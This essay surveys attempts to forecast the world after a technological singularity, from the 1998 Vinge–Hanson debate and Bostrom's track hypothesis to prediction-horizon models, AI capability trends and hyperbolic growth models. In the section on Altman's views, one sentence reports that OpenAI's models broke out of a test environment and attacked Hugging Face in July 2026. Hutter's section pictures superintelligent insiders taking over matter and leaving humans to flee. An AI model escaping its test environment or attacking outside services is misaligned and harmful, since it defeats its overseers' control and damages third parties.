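Bostrom also suggested a way to learn the goal in advance. He reasoned that people will either create superintelligences or become them, so people should be able to influence what superintelligences value. With very advanced technology, the superintelligences could then make the world match those values. Forecasting the later world might therefore only require working out what the people who create the first superintelligence will value.

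Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. A forecaster lists the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an attractor, Bostrom's term for the arrangement of the world that would satisfy that value as fully as possible. Once events are on a track to one of these attractors, they will inevitably reach it. If the dominant value is pleasure, for instance, the superintelligence will gradually arrange all the matter it controls into whatever produces the most pleasure.

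The hypothesis narrows an enormous range of possible worlds to a short list. It also predicts the outcome better than the steps leading to it. But Bostrom acknowledged that the forecaster might know little about that outcome. She might not be able to work out which physical structures produce the most pleasure, or imagine what it would be like to experience them. He thought humans might understand posthuman life in this sense no better than goldfish understand human life, yet still predict much of what posthumans would do.

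A mistake by the builders would be more damaging. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values that nobody intended. He found nothing implausible about one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build it. He considered such an accident a serious mistake, but one the builders might avoid. If such accidents are likely, the forecaster's short list is of little use, because human values no longer limit what the machine might value. The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values wins and stays the same. If several superintelligences with different values have to share the world, they may settle on a compromise that is not an attractor for any of them.

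### Competition between minds

A forecaster who expects many minds might not need to know any of their goals. Bostrom thought that if independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, though he suspected there might be only one agent. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, proposed using the sciences of mind to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", each with advantages and disadvantages. A forecaster could then ask when each kind would become possible and worthwhile to build, and which kinds selection would favour.

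Selection can be powerful even when differences in growth rate are small. Suppose one kind of mind makes up 1 percent of the population and grows by 10 percent a year, while the rest grow by 5 percent. The faster kind will make up half the population after about 99 years and 99 percent after about two centuries. To predict this, a forecaster needs to know the growth rates and have some reason to think they will last, but she doesn't need to understand what any of these minds is thinking.

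Hanson offered his own paper as an example of mathematical predictions about life after the singularity. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, found it well reasoned but thought its main assumptions lacked support. Hanson had assumed that there would be more than one superintelligence and that superintelligences would want to expand. Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence might study Hanson's conclusions, agree that they followed, and infer that all superintelligences would want to merge instead. Hanson had also argued that banking experts already know things that would help forecast banking after the singularity, but Clemmensen guessed that a lone superintelligence would have no use for banks.

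These are serious objections, because selection needs rivals and needs successful kinds to pass on what made them successful. In an essay attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a world where both conditions would be much weaker. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. Companies that fail can leave their knowledge to others, and few of their people die. Vinge expected competition among superhuman minds to be more like this, with minds merging to work on a large problem and later splitting into smaller minds. A forecaster could still ask which knowledge would spread, but could no longer count the minds on each side.

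Hanson's approach requires less knowledge of the builders than the track hypothesis does, and the two can give contradictory forecasts. If the builders create a mind that cares about pleasure and it has no rivals, the builders' values shape what follows. If it has many rivals that spend everything on growth, it may have to do the same or become insignificant, whatever the builders wanted. So the forecaster first has to estimate how many independent minds there will be, and neither method provides that estimate.

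### The 1998 exchange on unknowability

Much of this reasoning comes from a debate Hanson organised in 1998. Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. After Vinge replied, anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. Vinge noticed that most of his earlier critics had doubted that machines could ever equal human minds, while this group mainly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

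Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison with goldfish, in which people would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. The comparison assumes that no mind can understand much about minds far more intelligent than itself. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought at all. Human language can express an enormous range of ideas, and theories of logic and computation sharply distinguish such general systems from far more restricted ones. A slow computer can, given enough time and memory, run any program that a fast one can. Hanson thought that humans were general in this sense, and so could understand a great deal about minds much more capable than their own.

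In the posts collected from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan also argued that groups could exceed the limits of individuals. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Companies can still build and repair the plane because many people each understand a part of it.

Hal Finney, another participant, argued that even if people are to posthumans as insects are to people, humans might predict a few things about posthumans at a level humans can grasp. A butterfly doesn't know why someone might chase it with a net, but it avoids large animals, which is often enough to save it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. These examples offer some support for modest forecasts, but natural selection shaped the insects' behaviour by killing those that behaved wrongly. People would not want to learn about superintelligence that way, and selection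 did not prepare cockroaches for new dangers such as insecticide.

Other participants doubted that general abilities would help enough. Bailey (1998), in *Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue*, held that people could understand a world of weak superintelligences but not a world of strong ones. He thought this depended on whether some knowledge is forever beyond human reach. A participant in the same list's earlier thread on the singularity agreed with Hanson on that point but conceded that detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. He or she compared this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day.

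The same message described Vinge's real worry as an inability to imagine the possibilities, which is worse than choosing wrongly among them. A forecaster can reserve 20 percent of her probability for outcomes she hasn't thought of, but she can't say what those outcomes would mean for her pension. Hanson saw that the strong claim depended on this inability. The world would have to start creating kinds of mind that people can't now imagine before it had created many of the kinds they can, and the unimagined kinds would have to be the important ones. He found that hard to believe, but his argument from the generality of language doesn't rule it out, because people may be able to understand a concept once someone explains it and still be unable to come up with it beforehand.

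Bostrom objected on different grounds. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the later world, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because every choice would seem equally likely to lead to a good result. Anyone who works to make the outcome better, or prefers one route to another, therefore already believes that some forecasts are possible, though the argument doesn't prove that they are. Vinge believed this too. He hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer, and he wrote that if one happened, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

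In his replies, Vinge narrowed his position to saying that superhuman intelligence might plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he said that some of his reasons relied on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially analogies with networks of many computers.

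Vinge had also begun to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, while the rest organised vast amounts of information outside its awareness. Such a creature would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Its conscious thoughts would then be easier to imagine, but its decisions might not be, because they would still draw on far more information than a human could follow.

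Hanson had shown that the comparison with goldfish does not prove the strong claim, and Vinge offered no decisive argument to replace it. Vinge kept the weaker claim that forecasters should expect to understand less about the future than before. This is compatible with every method his critics proposed, since a forecaster can accept it and still predict that nothing will travel faster than light. But the critics did not show that their methods can predict what people most need to know. Bostrom's tracks and Hanson's selection both depend on conditions that nobody in 1998 could check, such as how many superintelligences there would be.

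Hanson was mostly satisfied with the weaker wording. In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, he granted that future technology might produce ways of thinking radically different from human ones. But after Vinge restated his two points in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Hanson gave up organising the discussion around them. In his reply on the list, he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived. Hanson also thought Vinge was unwilling to defend his dramatic opinions about how soon that would happen and how fast things would change afterwards.

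## The rival view: continuous change and a shrinking range of foresight

In 1998 Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, and that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Some other contributors to that year's exchange shared this view. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since made a similar case to a much larger audience.

### A horizon that depends on the observer

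Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, had stopped expecting a single point at which development would speed up without limit or break off unpredictably. He preferred the term "concept horizon", because a horizon implies an observer, can be entered at many points and keeps moving. At sea, for example, a person standing on deck can see about 5 kilometres and a lookout 30 metres up can see about 20, and the horizon recedes as they sail towards it.

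Chislenko thought that nobody had a good model of modern civilisation as a whole. He wrote that the singularity had therefore already arrived for most people, and that they would find the future mix of people and machines faster but about as confusing as the present one.

He also distrusted dates predicted by extending a single curve. People had tracked population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed, and each time they had picked the quantity that was about to peak. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. A boy one metre tall would reach a giraffe's height of five metres in under twelve years. Vinge agreed that people choose their curves this way, but he thought computing hardware deserved special attention because it might plausibly lead to superhuman minds.

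The philosopher Max More accepted that change would speed up and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. A superintelligence would need money, factories and the cooperation of slower people and companies, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

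Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on thinking and four on waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. A mind that thinks a million times faster cuts the six years to about three minutes, but the four years of waiting remain, so development is only two and a half times as fast. More's argument is strong where the waiting is hard to avoid, but weaker if the superintelligence can replace experiments with simulations, or build its own laboratories and run thousands of trials at once. More made an exception for a world in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology came before superintelligence.

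### How fast foresight would shrink

A simple model makes the view exact. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Suppose a forecaster's predictions stay useful across a fixed amount of change, K, and that change happens at a rate r(t). Her prediction horizon H, which is how far ahead her forecasts still beat an uninformed guess, is the time it takes for an amount K of change to happen:

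∫ₜ^(t+H) r(s) ds = K

Let one unit be the amount the world now changes in a year, and let K be 20 units. How the horizon changes depends on how r changes.

If the rate is constant, H = K/r. She can always see 20 years ahead.

If the rate grows exponentially, at a proportional rate g, the integral gives

H = (1/g) × ln(1 + gK/r(t))

The horizon keeps shrinking as r rises, but the logarithm stays above zero, so the horizon never disappears.

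If the rate is r = c/(T − t), it rises without limit as the date T approaches. Growth models with strong enough feedback behave like this. The integral is then c × ln((T − t)/(T − t − H)), and setting it equal to K gives

H = (T − t)(1 − e^(−K/c))

The horizon is a fixed fraction of the time left until T, so it reaches zero at T. If K/c equals ln 2, or about 0.69, the fraction is one half. In that case, if today's rate is one unit a year and K is 20, T is almost 29 years from now.

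| Years from now | Horizon at a constant rate | Horizon if the rate doubles every ten years | Horizon if the rate becomes infinite in 28.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 12.5 years | 14.4 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 7.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 20 years | 4.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 28 | 20 years | 2.6 years | 5 months |

Continuous change produces a wall only when its rate becomes infinite. Yet for the first 20 years, a forecaster facing a wall can see slightly further ahead than one facing exponential change. Neither could tell from her shrinking horizon which kind of change she faced.

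If the rate has any ceiling M, the horizon can never fall below K/M. More's argument about experiments and institutions in effect claims that such a ceiling exists, and the laws of physics presumably set one too. But a horizon can become useless long before it reaches zero. If the rate doubles every ten years for a century, the forecaster will see only about a week ahead. Someone who finances power stations that take five years to build can no longer see far enough ahead after about 17 years in the exponential case and 19 in the case with a wall. A shopkeeper who orders vegetables for the next morning would notice nothing on either date. As Chislenko suggested, people would lose sight of the future at different times, depending on what they need to foresee.

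Continuous change can follow any of these paths. AISafety.info notes that a continuous takeoff can eventually become very fast. Its example is the "slow takeoff" described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which ends in hyperbolic growth, the kind that would reach infinity at a finite date. At the other extreme, Vinge imagined a future in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of that of hardware. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and did not claim that it was true. Under this rule, exponentially better hardware would yield only steady progress in software, and foresight about software would not shrink.

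Foresight might even recover if change follows an S-shaped curve. One of the meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg lists is the midpoint of such a curve, where growth is fastest and starts to slow. The forecaster's horizon would be shortest around the midpoint and lengthen afterwards. Once less than K of change remained, the forecaster could foresee all of it.

### Why foresight might cover a fixed amount of change

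The way errors grow gives one reason to think K might be roughly fixed. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which the price and quantity of a product adjust to each other in turn. With some supply and demand curves, the market settles down. With others it becomes chaotic, and any uncertainty about its present state grows exponentially. If errors grow at a rate λ, an initial error δ reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after a time

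H = ln(Δ/δ)/λ

Suppose a trader knows today's price to within 1 percent, can tolerate an error of 50 percent, and faces errors that double every month. Her forecasts are good for less than six months. Here ln(Δ/δ) corresponds to K and λ to r, so her horizon halves if the market runs twice as fast. The market doesn't have to grow in this model, so a prediction horizon can exist without a singularity.

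If she measures today's price ten times more precisely, she gains only about three more months. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes the same point about computing power. He writes that beyond a certain time things become "too misty to compute", and that reducing the uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. If so, better forecasting tools would raise K only slowly. The horizon would still shrink if change sped up exponentially and those tools improved only steadily.

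Vinge has a good objection to the whole model, which treats all change alike. He thought strongly superhuman minds would bring a different kind of change. If he was right, K could drop close to zero for anything that depended on their decisions, even if r rose smoothly. The model shows how foresight would shrink if K held steady, but it gives no reason to expect K to hold steady once such minds exist.

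### From the outside and from the inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) took the observer's position more seriously than anyone had in the 1998 exchange. He compared outsiders, ordinary people watching a singularity, with insiders, minds running as software on ever faster computers.

He began with an argument he traced to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quoted in Yudkowsky's version. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

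An outsider whose forecasts hold for one doubling can see two years ahead at the start, one year ahead when two years remain, and six months ahead when one year remains. Her foresight always covers half the time left, as in the last column of the table. But an insider's own clock speeds up with the computers, so for her each doubling still takes two years. If her forecasts also hold for one doubling, she can always see two years of her own time ahead, and she never reaches the wall that exists on the outsider's calendar.

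Hutter argued that insiders might not notice the change. If their minds and surroundings sped up equally, life would seem normal to them, except that the world outside would appear to slow down and finally stop.

Outsiders would have a harder time. If the computers used a fixed amount of matter, people could at first record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow to keep up, and they could follow only coarse statistical properties. The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter doubted that people would still connect what they saw with intelligence. But if the computers took over more and more matter, people could hardly overlook what was happening, whether or not they understood it. Hutter expected them to find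 themselves competing for resources, probably with no option except to flee.

Hutter called these worlds caricatures, and real insiders would probably differ in speed from one another and from their surroundings. He also wrote that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, outsiders would keep up better, because they could replay a recording slowly and understand what was happening. He thought it unlikely that humans are so close to the limit.

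### Altman's smooth curve

Altman's account is close to the insider's. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon" and that the result had so far been less strange than he would have expected. He wrote that people are amazed that an AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He compared progress to an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

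The comparison is accurate for exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every two years will gain 31 times its present level over the next ten years, while it gained slightly less than its present level over the past ten. This is true in every year, so a future that looks steep is not evidence of an approaching break. But hyperbolic growth also looks steep ahead and flat behind, so the comparison doesn't count against a break either.

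Altman's main evidence is that people have got used to AI very quickly. This shows that they can adapt to change, but not that they can predict it. A commuter can adapt to a train that runs at random times by leaving home early, without being able to predict when it will come. Altman's own forecasts suggest that foresight varies a good deal by subject. He was willing to say what AI systems would probably do in 2026, but found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He still expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes.

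If change is gradual, people will also disagree about when the singularity happened. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Altman had told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." That month OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the incident did not show a singularity, because the models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's view with Kurzweil's, describing the latter as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That description fits Vinge better than Kurzweil, whose school bases its predictions on smooth curves.

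### Jumps in the history of technology

Historical data can help show how often technology has jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for discontinuities and measured each one by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has delivered a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

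AI Impacts first collected about ninety suggestions, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. They found 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them of more than a hundred years. But many of the trends before the jumps were too irregular to extrapolate reliably, and the researchers judged only 14 jumps to be both larger than a hundred years and clearly out of line with the past. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons.

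About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one of these large, clear jumps. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so both figures should be lower for technology in general. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound and warns that the data probably contain many small errors.

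Two of the trends concerned AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and changed the course of AI research, did not represent a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Ten years is a high threshold in a fast-moving field. A program that delivered eight years of progress overnight would not have counted, though it would have surprised almost everyone working on the problem.

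Whether progress counts as a jump can depend on which curve a researcher extends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early against a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern came only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic growth did not continue. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

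The rate of progress also often changed after a jump. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year. A new compound then raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A forecaster who corrected for the jump but kept the old rate would soon have been wrong again.

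### What recent AI trends can show

Measurements of newer AI systems also show faster progress without an obvious jump. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. The best score was 142.3 in December 2024, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts it at 167 in September 2026. It therefore rose by about 14 points a year, so the newer rate has held. By AI Impacts' standard, a single model would have to score about 140 points above the trend to count as a ten-year discontinuity.

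METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the newest models in its table. Time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

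A forecaster would expect the doubling time to fall on the way to a wall, since exponential growth has a constant doubling time. But a single drop from 196 days to 89 could equally be a one-time shift to faster exponential growth. To tell the two apart, she would need to see the doubling time keep falling, and METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure that. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR called values above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in 2026, had reached at least 16 hours. If a later model had jumped far ahead, METR could not use these tasks to measure the size of the jump.

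The choice of scale also affects how fast change appears. Since 2024, Epoch's index has risen by about the same number of points each year, while METR's figure has multiplied. In the model above, r would be constant on Epoch's scale and rise exponentially on METR's, although both cover much the same systems. A forecaster needs the scale that best tracks what she wants to predict, and neither of these was designed to track wages or wars. Sandberg thought that historical data on the rate of change could probably neither support nor refute claims about a prediction horizon.

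### Smooth causes with abrupt effects

More argued that even a sudden superintelligence would change the world gradually. Gradual progress in a technology can also cause a sudden change once it passes a threshold. Suppose a company wants a machine to do a job with twenty steps, all of which have to be right. If the machine gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes the job correctly in 12 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds in 82 percent of attempts, and at 99.9 percent in 98 percent. If the company needs a success rate of 95 percent before it can stop checking the work, it may change nothing for years and then reorganise a whole department within months.

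Grace found this pattern in several of the largest jumps. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots managed it in 1919, the record speed for crossing the ocean roughly quadrupled. Speed and range had both improved step by step, but the planes' speed did not affect the record until they had enough range to make the crossing.

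The same invention can also be an abrupt change for one person and irrelevant to another. In 1858, the first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. For a merchant who wanted to send a price, that was much faster than a ship, which took more than a week. But a report of more than about 1,400 words would still arrive sooner by ship.

Thresholds can make continuous progress feel sudden, but forecasters can sometimes predict the jump. An unpowered missile has to fly at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted that weapons delivery would suddenly become much faster once rockets had the range. That forecast required knowing in advance which threshold mattered. Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold, the critical mass of material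 needed for a chain reaction, but physicists discovered fission only in 1938. Before then, a forecaster who studied a thousand years of gradual progress in explosives could not have known to look for a threshold.

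## Growth models that carry a forecast through a break

Even without knowing which threshold comes next, a forecaster can build a default forecast from how earlier breaks changed the growth rate of the world economy. Some economists fit a single accelerating curve to thousands of years of output, with the Industrial Revolution as one steep stretch. Others treat history as a series of steady growth rates and look for a pattern in the jumps between them.

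### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Let y be world output, and suppose it grows according to

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of a·y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is greater than zero, growth is hyperbolic, because a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. This could happen because a larger economy supports more inventors, and everyone can use the same invention at once.

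Moving the y terms to one side and integrating from today, when output is y0, gives

(y0^(−b) − y^(−b))/b = a·t

As y grows without limit, y^(−b) shrinks to zero, so output becomes infinite at

T = 1/(a·b·y0^b)

Today's growth rate is a·y0^b, so T = 1/(b × today's growth rate). If the economy now grows at 4 percent a year and b is 0.5, T is 50 years. Output reaches four times today's level after 25 years, 25 times after 40, 100 times after 45 and 2,500 times after 49. At a steady 4 percent, it would reach only about six times today's level after 45 years.

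No economy can follow this curve to the end. The equation assumes that people reinvest every gain at once and that every invention spreads instantly, which is harmless when growth is 4 percent a year but absurd when output doubles every week. The blow-up date marks where the model stops applying, and Vinge likewise said he was not predicting literal infinities. Before that date, either growth will become much faster than today's or the feedback behind it will weaken, and the equation does not determine which.

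*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) recounts how the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of population estimates in 1960. They dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. The feedback then weakened because people had fewer children as they grew richer. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

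The predicted date also depends on which years of data a forecaster uses. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth in the first five centuries AD implies a blow-up between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one late in the twentieth century. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) found that population and economic output both gave a date of 2052, give or take ten years.

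### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson took the other approach in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using a history of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. Population is a fair guide to output for most of history because people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC.

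The best hyperbolic curve missed these data by 10 percent on average and reached infinity in 2004. A sum of four exponentials missed by 1.8 percent, and the model Hanson preferred, with three exponential growth modes, missed by 1.7 percent. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, although brain size is not a measure of output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
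|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The date for industry looks strange because Hanson allowed transitions to be gradual. If x is what the old mode would produce and y is what the new one would, he combined them as

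C = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

The economy switches abruptly to the larger of the two modes when p is large, but changes slowly when p is close to zero and the modes complement each other. His best fit has p at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry. With those values, the economy takes about 2,400 years to move from 10% to 90% of the way from hunting's growth rate to farming's. The same part of the transition from farming to industry takes about 430 years, with its midpoint in 2020.

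Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would bring a speed-up like one of the last three. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

Hanson found it harder to estimate when the next growth mode would arrive. He first assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, but industry had already passed 9.2, so the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting only the growth of each mode while it dominates gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

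### From three jumps to a fourth

If Hanson is right that every speed-up comes from the same distribution, the fourth is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last in size among the four. It therefore has only an even chance of falling within the range of the first three, which corresponds to 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Without brain size, only two earlier speed-ups remain, and the chance of the next one falling within their range drops to one in three.

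The choice of model matters even more. Hanson's sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, but it has an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Its speed-ups are much less regular and imply a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson gave a range of one month to four years and expected the shift to the new mode within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from the same week, he modelled the supply of investment instead and put fast growth about a century and a half away. The final version of his growth-modes paper, dated December 2000, claims only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode that doubles in days.

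One can also test the method on the last break. A forecaster in 1700 who knew the first two speed-ups would have predicted that the mode after farming would double every 3.7 to 6 years, close to the 6.3 years that Hanson later fitted. But if she had expected farming to last for as many doublings as hunting, she would have predicted that industry would become dominant around the year 3200.

Even the success with the growth rate is doubtful, because nobody has yet seen the world economy double in 6.3 years. Hanson's parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's data it only doubled. De Long's series allows for better and more varied goods, which Roodman leaves out, but that explains only part of the difference.

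Hanson ran his own test using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, against an actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it predicted that industry would not become dominant until 2060. He concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well he could extend a growth mode that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting one that has not.

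Hanson's growth model requires a gradual move from hunting to farming that began around 100,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he cited archaeologists who had found that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later ones. These finds fit his model, though he admitted that data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

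Extrapolating the pattern also requires a reason to expect it to continue. Hanson suggested that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would explain why farming and industry came when they did, but it doesn't guarantee that another mode will follow at some larger size. A faster mode would also be short. Even if output doubled only every two years, it would grow about a millionfold in 40 years, and Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades.

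### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether the great revolutions might be ordinary luck within a single accelerating process. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation. Put informally, his version is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

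Here s reflects how much output people reinvest, B corresponds to b above, and δ accounts for wear and loss. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, shocks have lasting effects. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The equation without shocks gives only one path, but adding them lets a forecaster simulate thousands of alternative histories and give a probability for each range of outcomes.

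Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In one of the simulated histories he plotted, the economy explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not by AD 5000. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95 percent interval of 2031 to 2063, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

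That interval assumes the model is correct and shows only how precisely the data determine the median. Other choices of data move the median considerably. When Roodman started the data a million years ago, he got medians of 2041 and 2060, depending on how many recent observations he included. When he fitted the model to population alone, he got 2175. Starting the data a million years ago also implied that early humans had a 98 percent chance of never reaching an economic explosion.

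Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each observation and then simulating the path to that observation. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be that high about once in a thousand times. The four figures since 1990 were all low. So chance alone does not explain the Industrial Revolution, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

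The recent slowdown makes the predicted date later. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6 percent a year. With b at 0.55 and no shocks, the blow-up formula gives 50 years from 2019, or 2069. For output to become infinite by 2047, growth would already have had to be about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. If growth stays at 3.6 percent, the predicted date will become a year later every year.

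Roodman still had a theoretical reason to take acceleration seriously. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The second generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it can add four units to each input, raising each from two to six. Output then grows ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

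Standard growth theory avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the size of the economy. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, observes that theories that explain steady exponential growth usually need one parameter to have exactly the right value. In the equation above, b must be exactly zero. But if b is only slightly above zero, the blow-up can still be far off. With b at 0.01 and growth at 3 percent, it is more than 3,000 years away.

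When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output took off as before and then collapsed to zero. He did not forecast unlimited wealth, but concluded that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Poor data, missing signs and a rival curve

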